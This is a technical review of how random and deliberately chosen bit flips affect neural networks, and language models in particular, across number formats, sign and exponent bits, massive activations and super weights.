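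The median also gives a rough upper limit on K. Thousands of bits flip in LeNetCNN at this rate, yet half of the runs had an error of 6.8% or less. If a critical bit is one whose flip always pushes the error above that level, at most about 700 of the network's millions of bits can be critical. With more than that, fewer than half of the runs would avoid flipping one. The same reasoning applies to the OPT-125M experiment in *Rotated Robustness*, where 26 of 500 runs collapsed at a bit-flip rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Under the model, that result corresponds to about 180 critical bits among hundreds of millions.

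Random tests can easily miss so few bits. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) compared random and chosen flips in an INT8 version of the image classifier ResNet-18, whose weights take up 93 million bits. After 100 random flips, its accuracy on ImageNet dropped by less than one percentage point. Thirteen chosen flips reduced it from about 70% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. The chance that 100 random flips include at least one of those 13 bits is about 1 in 70,000.

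The 13 flips did their damage together, and the network might tolerate each one alone, so the 13 bits are not necessarily critical in the model's sense. The random test also doesn't rule out critical bits in ResNet-18. Rakin and colleagues ran each configuration five times, which makes 500 random flips. Even if all 500 were harmless, up to about 0.6% of the bits, or more than half a million, could still be critical at the 95% confidence level. In the floating-point version of the same network, flipping the highest exponent bit of a single randomly chosen weight was enough to wreck the network.

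An average score can also hide damage. Sun and colleagues found that language models under random bit flips could appear resilient when judged by accuracy, even though the quality of their text fell significantly.

### Whether larger networks have more critical bits

If critical bits made up the same share of every network, the number of critical bits, K, would grow in proportion to model size. There is little evidence on whether it does, and some of that evidence suggests it does not.

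Rakin and colleagues counted how many chosen bit flips it took to push four INT8 image classifiers below 0.2% accuracy. The median was 13 for ResNet-18, 11 for ResNet-34 and 11 for ResNet-50, which has more than twice as many bits as ResNet-18. AlexNet, an older network with 489 million bits, took 17. Larger networks were no harder to destroy. The small differences between these medians mean little, because in the team's tests on small photographs, repeated attacks on a single network took between 8 and 31 flips. The count also describes only the worst bits the team could find, and two networks with the same count could have very different values of K.

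In *FKeras*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) flipped every weight bit in four networks, one at a time. This is feasible only in tiny networks. Three of the four compress sensor readings from a particle detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and the other classifies small photographs. The researchers counted a bit as sensitive if flipping it raised a compression network's average error at all, or made the classifier mislabel at least one more of 8,313 images.

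| Network | Weight bits | Sensitive bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, small | 10,240 | 10,240 | 100% |
| Compression, medium | 12,720 | 8,080 | 63.5% |
| Compression, large | 61,344 | about 4,000 | 6.55% |
| Image classifier | 459,520 | about 380,000 | 82.7% |

The larger compression networks had fewer sensitive bits, both in number and as a share of all their bits. Under the critical-bit model, the large network would tolerate about two and a half times the error rate of the small one, despite having six times as many bits. Weng and colleagues conclude that larger, more accurate networks have significantly fewer sensitive bits. But the three networks also differ in their layers and number formats. The image classifier, the largest of the four networks, has by far the most sensitive bits, but its task and its definition of "sensitive" are different, so it neither confirms nor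 refutes the pattern.

"Sensitive" is also a much weaker condition than "critical". In the medium network, flips in the sign bits caused 71% of the total damage, though sign bits are only a sixth of all bits. Many of the other sensitive bits barely changed the error when flipped.

Weng and colleagues then tested the effect of many bit flips together. Radiation near the detector flips about one bit every 15 seconds, and the chip reloads its weights every four hours, so 960 flips can accumulate between reloads. The team flipped 960 random bits of the medium network in each of 14,000 trials. When they protected the 8,080 sensitive bits, the remaining flips, which would have numbered about 350 per trial, caused no errors. In this network, then, bits that were harmless when flipped individually were also harmless when flipped together, as the critical-bit model assumes.

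The unprotected trials fit the model less well. Around 610 of the 960 flips would have hit sensitive bits, so by the formula almost every trial should have shown extra error. Yet 13.4% of the trials apparently showed none, probably because many flips have small effects and some of them cancel out.

A bit flip can correct a network's wrong answer. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reports nearly 825 million classifications by an 8-bit version of the digit-recognition network LeNet, each with one flipped bit in the image, the weights, the biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums) or the values passed between layers. The flip left the answer unchanged in 99.85% of cases. In 325,784 cases it corrected a wrong answer, which offset about 40% of the new mistakes that other flips caused. Overall accuracy fell only from 98.05% to 97.99%.

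In a classifier like this, most harmful flips affect some images and not others, which a single number K cannot describe properly. A model with a single K works best for flips so large that they ruin the output for every input.

### Size when every model receives the same number of flips

Experiments with one fault per run measure only the average harm from a flip. If larger models were still more fragile under this test, their larger number of bits could not be the cause.

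Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per run in three language models with FP16 weights: Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights), a DeepSeek model (6.9 billion) and Gemma (8.5 billion). The largest average losses were 4.25% on multiple-choice tests and 5.01% on tasks requiring longer answers. When a weight was corrupted while the model read the prompt, the average loss over all 13 tasks, calculated from their published results, was 1.6 percentage points for Phi, 1.3 for DeepSeek and 1.7 for Gemma. These losses show no clear trend with size, but the range of sizes is narrow and the models come from different developers. DeepSeek also had the lowest normal scores on most of the tasks, and a model already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

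Chai and colleagues found that the larger model in each family failed less often per fault overall, but its weakest layers were more vulnerable. In Llama 3.2 with 1.2 billion weights, no layer passed on more than 10% of its errors to the output. In the version with 3.2 billion weights, the first layer passed on almost 30%.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that larger language models lost less accuracy than smaller ones from the same number of bit flips, in tests of models with up to 70 billion weights. The paper describes its method too loosely for this to be strong evidence.

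These studies give no evidence that an average flip does more harm in a larger language model, and it may do somewhat less. A large model can still collapse at a low error rate because even a low rate flips many of its bits. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one corrupted weight lowered the average score of Huang and colleagues' three models from 61.2% to 59.3%, a loss of about 3% of the correct answers. At an error rate of one in a billion bits, Llama-3.1-8B receives 128 weight flips on average. If each flip independently spoiled 3% of the correct answers, fewer than 2% would be left. This rough estimate ignores the difference between FP16 and BF16, but it fits the collapse that Ko and colleagues saw in Llama-3.1-8B at that rate, so the two results could reflect the same fragility.

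The most recent comparison of language models at fixed error rates is Wen, Ma and colleagues' *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026). They flipped random weight bits in models with 1 to 8 billion weights and tested them on competition mathematics and programming, with ten trials per setting. Some larger models began to degrade at lower error rates than smaller ones, which is consistent with larger models receiving more flips at the same rate. But size alone did not determine the order in which models degraded, and the type of task also mattered. In the programming test, most failures at rates up to 10⁻⁹ were answers that read normally but contained faulty logic. Above that rate, all the failed answers were strings of meaningless tokens.

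Wen and colleagues also collected typical error rates for real hardware from earlier studies. The last column of the table converts these rates into the number of bit flips in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights.

| Hardware | Bit error rate | Average flips in a 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre memory with error correction | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 to 1 |
| On-chip memory at normal voltage | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ | 11 to 1,120 |
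| On-chip memory at reduced voltage | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,120 to 11,200 |
| Systems exposed to radiation | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 112,000 to 1.1 million |

The first row is the only one in which a model of this size receives at most about one flip, as single-fault experiments assume. LeNetCNN has 9.6 million weight bits, so it would average no more than one flip even in on-chip memory at reduced voltage.

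## Exponent bits and the choice of number format

The number of critical bits in a network depends partly on its number format. In a floating-point weight, a flip in the highest exponent bit can change the value so much that the whole network fails. Integer and fixed-point weights have no exponent bits, so flips in them usually cause much smaller errors.

### What one flip does to a weight

The exponent bits of a floating-point number form a whole number in binary. The lowest bit counts for 1, the next for 2, then 4, 8 and so on, so bit k (counting from zero) is worth 2^k. Because this whole number sets the power of two, flipping bit k from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by

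2^(2^k)

and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. FP32 and BF16 have eight exponent bits, so the highest has k = 7 and a factor of 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. FP16 has five, so its highest has k = 4 and a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

A weight of 0.01 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁷. FP32 and BF16 add 127 to the exponent before storing it, which gives 120, or 01111000 in binary. FP16 adds 15, which gives 8, or 01000. The table shows what 0.01 becomes after a single flip.

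| Flipped bit | FP32 and BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Exponent, highest | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | 655 |
| Exponent, 2nd | 5 × 10⁻²² | 0.00002 |
| Exponent, 3rd | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.16 |
| Exponent, 4th | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.04 |
| Exponent, 5th | 0.00004 | 0.02 |
| Exponent, 6th | 0.16 | none |
| Exponent, 7th | 0.04 | none |
| Exponent, 8th | 0.02 | none |
| Fraction, highest | 0.014 | 0.014 |

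(The FP16 result for the second exponent bit is less than half of what the formula predicts, because FP16 follows a different rule when all the exponent bits are 0.)

In INT8, the damage from a single bit flip has a fixed limit. If the format covers the range from −0.5 to 0.5, one step is about 0.004, and a weight of 0.01 rounds to three steps. Flipping the highest bit moves the weight by 128 steps, to about −0.49. Flipping any other bit moves it by at most 0.25.

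A linear layer multiplies weights by activations and sums the products. If a weight that should be 0.01 becomes −0.49, the error in the sum is moderate. If it becomes 655, its product will often outweigh all the others combined, and if it becomes 3.4 × 10³⁶, its product will do so whenever the activation is not zero.

### Why flips from 0 to 1 do the damage

In all three floating-point formats, the highest exponent bit is 0 for numbers with a magnitude below 2 and 1 for all others. Nearly all trained weights have magnitudes much smaller than 2, so flipping this bit almost always changes it from 0 to 1 and makes the weight enormous.

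If a number is at least 1 but less than 2, flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. In FP32, the flip changes the exponent bits from 01111111 to 11111111, a pattern reserved for infinity and NaN. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity, and any other weight in this range becomes NaN. The same happens in BF16 and FP16. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error can spread through the rest of the network. Few ordinary weights are this large, but the scaling factors in batch-normalisation layers are often close to 1.

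Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 reduces a number's magnitude. In FP32, the second, third and fourth exponent bits are all 1 for any magnitude between about 0.00003 and 2. Most weights fall in that range, so a flip in one of these bits can only shrink them. At worst the weight drops to almost zero, which is nearly the same as removing it from the network. The error is no larger than the weight itself, and networks usually tolerate the loss of one weight well.

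In *Bi-LORD*, Azziz, Ruospo and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network with 61,706 weights and biases, all smaller than 1. They injected 600 random faults at each of the 32 bit positions, one at a time, and tested the damaged network on 500 images. At least half of the flips in the highest exponent bit greatly reduced accuracy. Flips in the next four bits divided weights by factors of up to 2⁶⁴ but usually hardly changed the output.

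### Half of the weights in 19 image classifiers

In one early experiment, a classifier with errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights lost no more than 5% of its accuracy. Such results gave researchers good reason to think that networks tolerate random errors. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, challenged this view by flipping single bits in 19 FP32 image classifiers. They called a parameter (a weight or another trained number) vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits made the network lose more than 10% of its accuracy.

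The team tested every bit of every parameter in eight small digit-recognition networks, but only the exponent bits in six networks for small colour photographs. In five large ImageNet networks, they tested only the highest exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters, so the figures for those networks are conservative. On average, about half of the parameters were vulnerable. In most of the networks, the worst single flip destroyed more than 90% of the accuracy.

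The next table shows ten of the 19 networks. For the ImageNet networks, the last column is the share in the sample multiplied by the total number of parameters.

| Network | Images | Parameters | Vulnerable share | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small baseline network | digits | 21,840 | 50.2% | 10,972 |
| Same network with PReLU | digits | 21,843 | 99.2% | 21,663 |
| LeNet-5 | digits | 61,706 | 46.8% | 28,879 |
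| AlexNet, small version | small photographs | 2.5 million | 47.3% | 1.2 million |
| VGG16, small version | small photographs | 14.7 million | 46.2% | 6.8 million |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 27.2 million | 40.8% | about 11 million |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 25.6 million | 47.8% | about 12 million |
| DenseNet161 | ImageNet | 28.9 million | 49.0% | about 14 million |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 61.1 million | 47.3% | about 29 million |
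| VGG16 | ImageNet | 138.4 million | 42.1% | about 58 million |

Almost all the harmful flips hit exponent bits, especially the highest one. When Hong and colleagues counted harmful flips by direction in five of the networks, all of the roughly 1.56 million went from 0 to 1. Most of the vulnerable parameters had only one bit that was harmful to flip. LeNet-5, for example, had 28,902 harmful flips in 28,879 vulnerable parameters.

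The share is close to half rather than 100% because most of these networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When a negative weight becomes enormous, it usually produces a huge negative number, which ReLU sets to zero. The network with the 99% share uses PReLU, which lets negative numbers through.

Otherwise the architecture made little difference. Among the ImageNet networks, InceptionV3 had the lowest share, but this rose to 46.5% when Hong and colleagues left out the extra branches that it uses only during training. Doubling the width of every layer changed the share from 50.2% to 50.0% in one network and from 46.7% to 46.8% in another.

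The number of critical bits, K, grows in proportion to the number of weights in Hong and colleagues' FP32 networks, but the larger models among Weng and colleagues' compression networks had fewer sensitive bits. The estimate of 12 million for ResNet-50 is close to the 12.5 million assumed in the earlier worked example.

In VGG16, 42.1% of the parameters have at least one critical bit among their 32, so a random flip in the weights has at least a 1.3% chance of being harmful. At that rate, only about one run in four would get through 100 random flips without a harmful one. Rakin and colleagues' INT8 version of ResNet-18 lost less than one percentage point of accuracy after 100 flips. Hong and colleagues found a similar contrast in digit recognition, where storing the weights as low-precision integers or single bits cut the share of vulnerable parameters from 50% to between 1% and 2%.

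### Comparing formats in the same network

The most direct way to measure the effect of a format is to run one network in several formats and inject the same kind of fault into each. Li, Hari and colleagues published such an experiment in 2017 and look back on it in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025). They simulated a chip running four image classifiers in six formats and flipped one bit per run. They counted a flip as an error if it changed the network's top answer.

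Errors changed the network's answer 260 times as often with one 32-bit format as with another. The paper's introduction calls them floating-point formats with 21 and 5 exponent bits, but its methods section lists them as fixed-point formats with 21 and 5 bits before the binary point. The methods section must be right, because none of the floating-point formats in the experiment divides its bits that way.

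The 260-fold gap therefore comes from the formats' ranges, not from exponents. The fragile format covers values up to about two million, and the robust one up to 32. Flipping the highest value bit changes a number by about a million in the fragile format and by 16 in the robust one. A format is fragile when its range is much wider than the network needs, and exponent bits are the most common way to get such a range.

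Haripriya and Tudu varied the number of exponent bits directly in *Fault Robustness of Custom Floating-Point and Integer Formats*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They compared 14 formats in three small image classifiers on three sets of photographs, with random faults that flipped several bits in memory. E4M11, a 16-bit format with four exponent bits and 11 fraction bits, performed best overall.

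| Format | Exponent bits | Factor for the highest exponent bit | Average of worst accuracy losses from exponent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4M11 | 4 | 256 | 6.1% |
| FP16 | 5 | 65,536 | 34.6% |
| BF16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 36.2% |

Without faults, E4M11 lost only 0.23% accuracy compared with FP32. The fifth exponent bit reduced these networks' robustness far more than the next three did. From FP16 to BF16, the factor by which a flip in the top exponent bit can scale a value grows by more than 30 orders of magnitude, but the accuracy loss grows by only 1.6 percentage points. This is probably because an error of a few hundred already outweighs the other terms in a layer's sum, so a larger error can do little more harm.

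Integers avoid exponent faults, but they can be less precise. In Haripriya and Tudu's tests, INT16 had about 12 times as much rounding noise as E4M11 while using the same memory. INT8 was much coarser than INT16 and lost more accuracy on the harder tasks.

The effect of a bit flip in FP8 should depend on the version. E5M2 has as many exponent bits as FP16, so a flip in the highest one multiplies a typical value by 65,536. In E4M3 the factor is only 256, as in E4M11. A random flip hits the highest exponent bit one time in eight in FP8, twice as often as in FP16, but this makes no difference at a fixed bit error rate because each weight has one such bit in either format. The 14 formats Haripriya and Tudu compared included 8-bit floating-point ones, and E4M11 still offered the best balance of accuracy and robustness.

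Posits are a newer number format that replaces part of the exponent with a variable-length code called the regime, which leaves more fraction bits for values near 1. In a 32-bit posit, flipping the first regime bit turns 0.01 into about 6.6. Flipping the sign bit instead turns 0.01 into about −110, because the sign also changes how the hardware reads the exponent.

These errors are far smaller than 3.4 × 10³⁶, but Azziz and colleagues found that flips in either bit damaged LeNet-5 about as badly as flips in the highest exponent bit of FP32. A posit therefore has two dangerous bits, while an FP32 number has one. Flips in the other bits caused occasional large losses, and these were also more common in posits than in FP32. However, an earlier study they cite favoured posits in two machine-learning systems, so it is unclear whether posits make networks more or less robust.

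### A test on a real memory chip

Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared formats on real hardware in *The Weight of a Bit*. They loaded sections of up to four megabytes from four image classifiers into a memory chip and disturbed the chip with an electromagnetic pulse. Then they put each corrupted section back into its network and measured the network's accuracy. The table shows results for VGG-11, which classifies about 68% of images correctly in all four formats when there are no faults.

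| Format | Accuracy with first section corrupted | Middle section | Last section |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| FP16 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| INT8 | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| INT4 | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

The three ResNets in the study fell to chance accuracy in both floating-point formats, whichever section was corrupted. With INT8, ResNet-50 kept 49% accuracy when the last section was corrupted, but only 5% when a middle section was. The INT8 networks did better even though each corrupted section held about four million weights, compared with about one million in FP32.

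This comparison probably overstates the advantage of integers. The pulse corrupted many bytes at once, and it often set all eight bits of a byte to 1, or all but the last. Four such bytes in a row form an FP32 number of around 10³⁸ or a NaN. In signed INT8, the same bytes are −1 and −2, which are close to zero. A pulse that tended to set only the highest bit of each byte would have done much more damage in INT8. Even with this pattern, damage to the first section destroyed every network, so integers gave little protection against many errors early in the network.

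### Flips in shared scale factors

A quantised network stores its integers along with their step size, or scale factor, which is usually a floating-point number that many weights share. If the highest exponent bit of this number flips, all of those weights grow by the same enormous factor.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) includes this risk in a mathematical ranking of number formats by resilience. Networks with one-bit weights rank highest, followed by plain integers, integers with scale factors, and floating point. In the worst case, an error in a scale factor is as large as an error in a floating-point weight. The ranking is based on formulas for the largest possible errors, so it does not show how often a real network would fail.

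Suppose that 128 INT8 weights share one FP16 scale factor. The weights take up 1,024 bits and the scale 16, and only one of these 1,040 bits is the scale's highest exponent bit. In FP16 weights, one bit in 16 is a highest exponent bit. A random flip is therefore 65 times less likely to hit such a bit in the quantised network, but when it does, it corrupts 128 weights instead of one. If the scale were 0.004, the flip would raise it to about 260, and a weight stored as the integer 43 would change from 0.17 to more than 11,000. With larger groups, a random flip is less likely to hit this bit but corrupts more weights when it does.

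Quantisation can also limit the damage from computation faults. Many systems convert an INT8 layer's 32-bit sums back to INT8, which caps values that are too large at the format's maximum. In tests on language models, *ReaLM* (2025) found that errors in low bits of the sum hardly mattered and that the harm from errors in high bits levelled off because of this conversion.

Using integers in only part of a model can also help. Huang and colleagues converted one type of layer in Phi-3.5-mini from FP16 to INT8 and injected computation faults as the model produced its first token. The faults lowered accuracy on the ARC science questions by 3.4 percentage points in the original model and by 1.4 points in the mixed version, although the mixed version was 0.8 points less accurate without faults.

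### Whether BF16 is the most fragile format

Huang and colleagues found that language models recovered best from bit flips when they used quantised integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16, which most language models now use. They give this order without accuracy figures for each format. They attribute BF16's last place to its large exponent field, and they found that flips in FP16's highest exponent bit did far more harm than flips elsewhere.

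The size of the exponent field can explain why BF16 did worse than FP16, but not why it did worse than FP32, which has the same eight exponent bits. A better explanation is that Huang and colleagues normally flip one bit per run. A flip at a random position hits the highest exponent bit one time in 16 in BF16 and one time in 32 in FP32, so the average flip should do about twice as much harm in BF16. At a fixed bit error rate, this difference cancels out because an FP32 model receives twice as many flips as a BF16 model with the same number of weights.

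In *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024) found FP32 more fragile than both FP16 and BF16, which appears to contradict this ranking. But they studied permanent faults, in which one bit in a chip always reads as 0 or always as 1, and this result concerns exponent bits stuck at 0. Such a fault can never turn a 0 into a 1, so it can only make numbers smaller. In most cases it raised the error rate by less than 1%. The team suggests that BF16's lower precision keeps values from deviating too far, but did not test this.

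Exponent bits stuck at 1 did much more harm, particularly the highest one, and Mubarik and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of fault. The FP32 result therefore covers a mild type of error and is weak evidence about random flips, which can go in either direction. In Haripriya and Tudu's more relevant comparison, BF16 did only slightly worse than FP16. BF16 may be the most fragile common format per flip, but there is no good evidence that it is much more fragile than FP32 at the same bit error rate.

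### Why models in the same format still differ

Exponent bits explain much of the difference between formats, but they can't explain on their own why one FP32 network tolerates more flips than another, because every FP32 weight has eight exponent bits. The Ares comparison also found a 1,500-fold spread in tolerance in a format with no exponent bits.

In Hong and colleagues' results, networks that use the same number format differ little in the share of their parameters that are vulnerable. Across the 19 networks, that share varied by a factor of 2.4, or 1.3 without the PReLU network. The number of vulnerable parameters varied about 5,000-fold, from roughly 11,000 to 58 million, almost entirely because some networks are so much larger than others. If each vulnerable parameter has one critical bit, the critical-bit model predicts that tolerable error rates vary by about as much, but Hong and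 colleagues did not measure those rates.

The harm from a bit flip can also depend on the values a network stores. In FP16, a flip in the highest exponent bit turns 0.01 into 655 but 0.4 into about 26,000. In INT8, the largest weights in a layer usually determine the step size. If they reach 5 instead of 0.5, the steps are ten times as large, and a flip in the highest bit moves a weight by about 5. Most of the weights in that layer may still be close to 0.01, so the error would be about 500 times their size. Two INT8 networks can therefore differ a lot in how much harm a typical flip does.

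The effect of a bit flip also depends on what happens after it. Li and colleagues report how often faults changed the answers of two ImageNet classifiers, NiN and AlexNet, in two number formats.

| Network | FP32 | FP16 | FP32 result as a multiple of FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | 1.62% | 0.28% | 5.8 |
| AlexNet | 0.38% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

In FP32, faults changed NiN's answer about four times as often as AlexNet's. In FP16, the two networks were about equally robust, given a margin of error of at least 0.1 percentage points. Switching from FP32 to FP16 made NiN much more robust but made no clear difference to AlexNet. Li and colleagues point out that AlexNet has normalisation layers, which shrink extreme values before they spread, and that NiN has none.

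### Severe damage from sign flips

A flip in the sign bit turns a weight w into −w, changing it by twice its size. For a weight of 0.01, the change is only 0.02. Even so, a few sign flips in the wrong places can ruin a network. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) showed this in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* by comparing random sign flips with deliberately chosen ones.

Random sign flips usually did little harm. Many of the 48 ImageNet classifiers tested showed no consistent loss of accuracy even after 100,000 flips, but at least 16 lost half or more of their accuracy. Exponent bits played no part in this difference. Model size may have, because 100,000 flips affect a much larger share of the weights in a small network.

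Two chosen sign flips destroyed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy. In one set of tests, ten chosen flips removed 28% of ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy and 99.9% of MobileNetV2's. Galil and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from five families and found no clear link between size and damage.

They also compared chosen flips in the sign bit with chosen flips in the highest exponent bit. The table shows how much of its accuracy each network lost after ten flips.

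| Network | Sign bits | Highest exponent bits |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.8% | 37.4% |
| VGG-11 | 91.8% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 70.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.8% | 82.4% |
| MobileNetV3 | 99.4% | 91.9% |
| RegNetY-16GF | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| AlexNet | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 70.6% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 56.3% | 99.9% |

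Galil and colleagues conclude that sign flips usually do more damage than exponent flips in image models. Their figures offer only modest support for this, since sign flips did more harm in six networks and exponent flips in four, with one tie. Still, EfficientNet-B0 surprisingly kept most of its accuracy after ten flips in the highest exponent bit. One possible explanation is that some of the affected weights were 2 or larger. Their highest exponent bit would already be 1, so the flip would shrink them to almost nothing. This changes a weight by about its own size, which is half the change a sign flip causes.

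In language models, exponent flips did more damage than sign flips. Galil and colleagues tested three models on 50 competition mathematics problems. One chosen exponent flip left each model with no correct answers. Two chosen sign flips had the same effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which normally solves 78% of the problems, but it took more sign flips to do this to the other two models.

The models also differed under random sign flips. Qwen3-30B-A3B still solved 70% of the problems after 27 flips. After 100 flips, Qwen3-4B's score had fallen from 86% to 80%, and Nemotron Nano 8B's from 94% to 92%. By contrast, a single random flip in the highest exponent bit reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 6%.

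## Extreme activations that magnify a weight error

The same number of bit flips can damage two models very differently, even when both store their weights in the same number format. One proposed reason is that some models have extremely large activations, which magnify errors in the weights that multiply them.

Researchers use "extreme activation" both for activations caused by a fault and for those that arise during training. A flipped exponent bit, for instance, can turn a weight into a number near 10³⁶ and produce an extreme activation, which clipping can often catch. Many language models also have extreme activations without any fault, and these affect how much harm a later bit flip does.

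### How an activation scales an error

If a flip changes a weight by ΔW and that weight multiplies channel j (position j in the activation vector), the affected output for token i changes by

Δy = xᵢⱼ × ΔW

If a bit flip changes a weight on input channel j by ΔW, the error in that layer's corresponding output is exactly ΔW times the channel's activation, because every other product in the sum stays the same. Over a whole text, the largest error in that output is ΔW times the largest activation that channel j reaches. Later layers may shrink or amplify the error.

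With an INT8 step of 0.004, a flip in the highest bit changes a weight by about 0.5. This shifts the output by 0.1 if the activation is 0.2, and by 3 if the activation is 6. With an activation of 141, which occurs in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the error is about 70.

### Outlier channels and massive activations

An outlier channel has large activations for many different tokens. Under the definition Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2022, its activations must exceed 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 10 such channels in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B.

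They also described a rarer and more extreme phenomenon called a massive activation, which is a single number, at one channel and one token, that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times as large as the median. In one example from Llama-2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. This model has at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 numbers that a layer passes on for a short sentence. They always occur in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In the two Llama models, none of the outlier channels had massive activations.

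Most current language models shrink massive activations before they reach the weights. These activations sit in a running vector that the transformer keeps for each token. Each block takes a normalised copy of this vector as input and adds its result to the original. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the usual form of normalisation limits the magnitude of each value to the square root of the number of channels. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 channels, so the limit is 64, although a learned scale for each channel can then change the value.

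At the first token of Llama-2-7B, the two massive activations average about 2,557 and −1,507. Normalisation reduces them to roughly 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.004. A weight error is multiplied by its input, so at this token an error in one of the two massive channels is greatly magnified, while an error in an ordinary channel has almost no effect. The damage may spread to other tokens, because later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens with massive activations.

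### Weights on which a whole model depends

Extreme activations can also make a model fragile because it depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting four ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their average values had no effect either, so the model seems to use them as constants.

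In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced these activations to individual weights, which they call super weights. A super weight sits in the last matrix of a feed-forward block, usually in an early layer. It multiplies an input that is already large, and the product becomes the massive activation. The super weight they found in Llama-2-7B writes to channel 2533, one of the two channels that Sun, Chen and colleagues had identified.

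The table shows what happened when Yu and colleagues set weights in the original Llama-7B to zero.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other very large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored by hand | 50.1% | 721 |

Restoring the massive activation recovered only about two fifths of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also affect accuracy in other ways. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had one to three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six.

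Unlike an ordinary floating-point weight, a super weight is also vulnerable to flips that make it smaller. In FP16 or BF16, flipping one of its higher exponent bits from 1 to 0 can do almost as much harm as removing the weight. Similarly, INT8 stores a super weight as 127 or −127 if it is the largest in its group, and flipping the highest bit changes that value to −1 or 1.

Random flips will rarely hit such a weight, though. Six super weights in a 16-bit format take up 96 bits. At an error rate of one in a billion, about one run in 10 million would flip any of them. Super weights therefore cannot explain why a floating-point model such as Llama-3.1-8B collapses at that error rate. They could matter more in INT8 models, which have far fewer critical bits of other kinds.

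### Which models have them

Most large language models studied have massive activations, but some depend on them more than others. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set these activations to zero in a wide range of models. The table shows perplexity on WikiText for 15 of them.

| Model | Normal perplexity | Massive activations set to zero |
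|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
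| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.76 | none found |

Zeroing the massive activations destroyed Gemma-7B's performance but barely affected Gemma-2-9B's, even though both models come from the same developer. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would degrade, but the damage tended to be worse where the massive activations appeared and disappeared abruptly.

Results for super weights are less complete. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, and did the same for Llama-3-8B. Perplexity rose to at least 3,500 in all five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, two Llama 3.2 models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, they instead removed the two largest weights, which had no effect.

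The second group may still have super weights. Yu and colleagues had already shown that a super weight need not be among a model's very largest weights, which is why they search for spikes in the activations. Owen and colleagues' table shows that the two Llama 3.2 models depend heavily on massive activations. Some of the models' weights must produce these activations, and Subramanian and colleagues probably removed the wrong weights.

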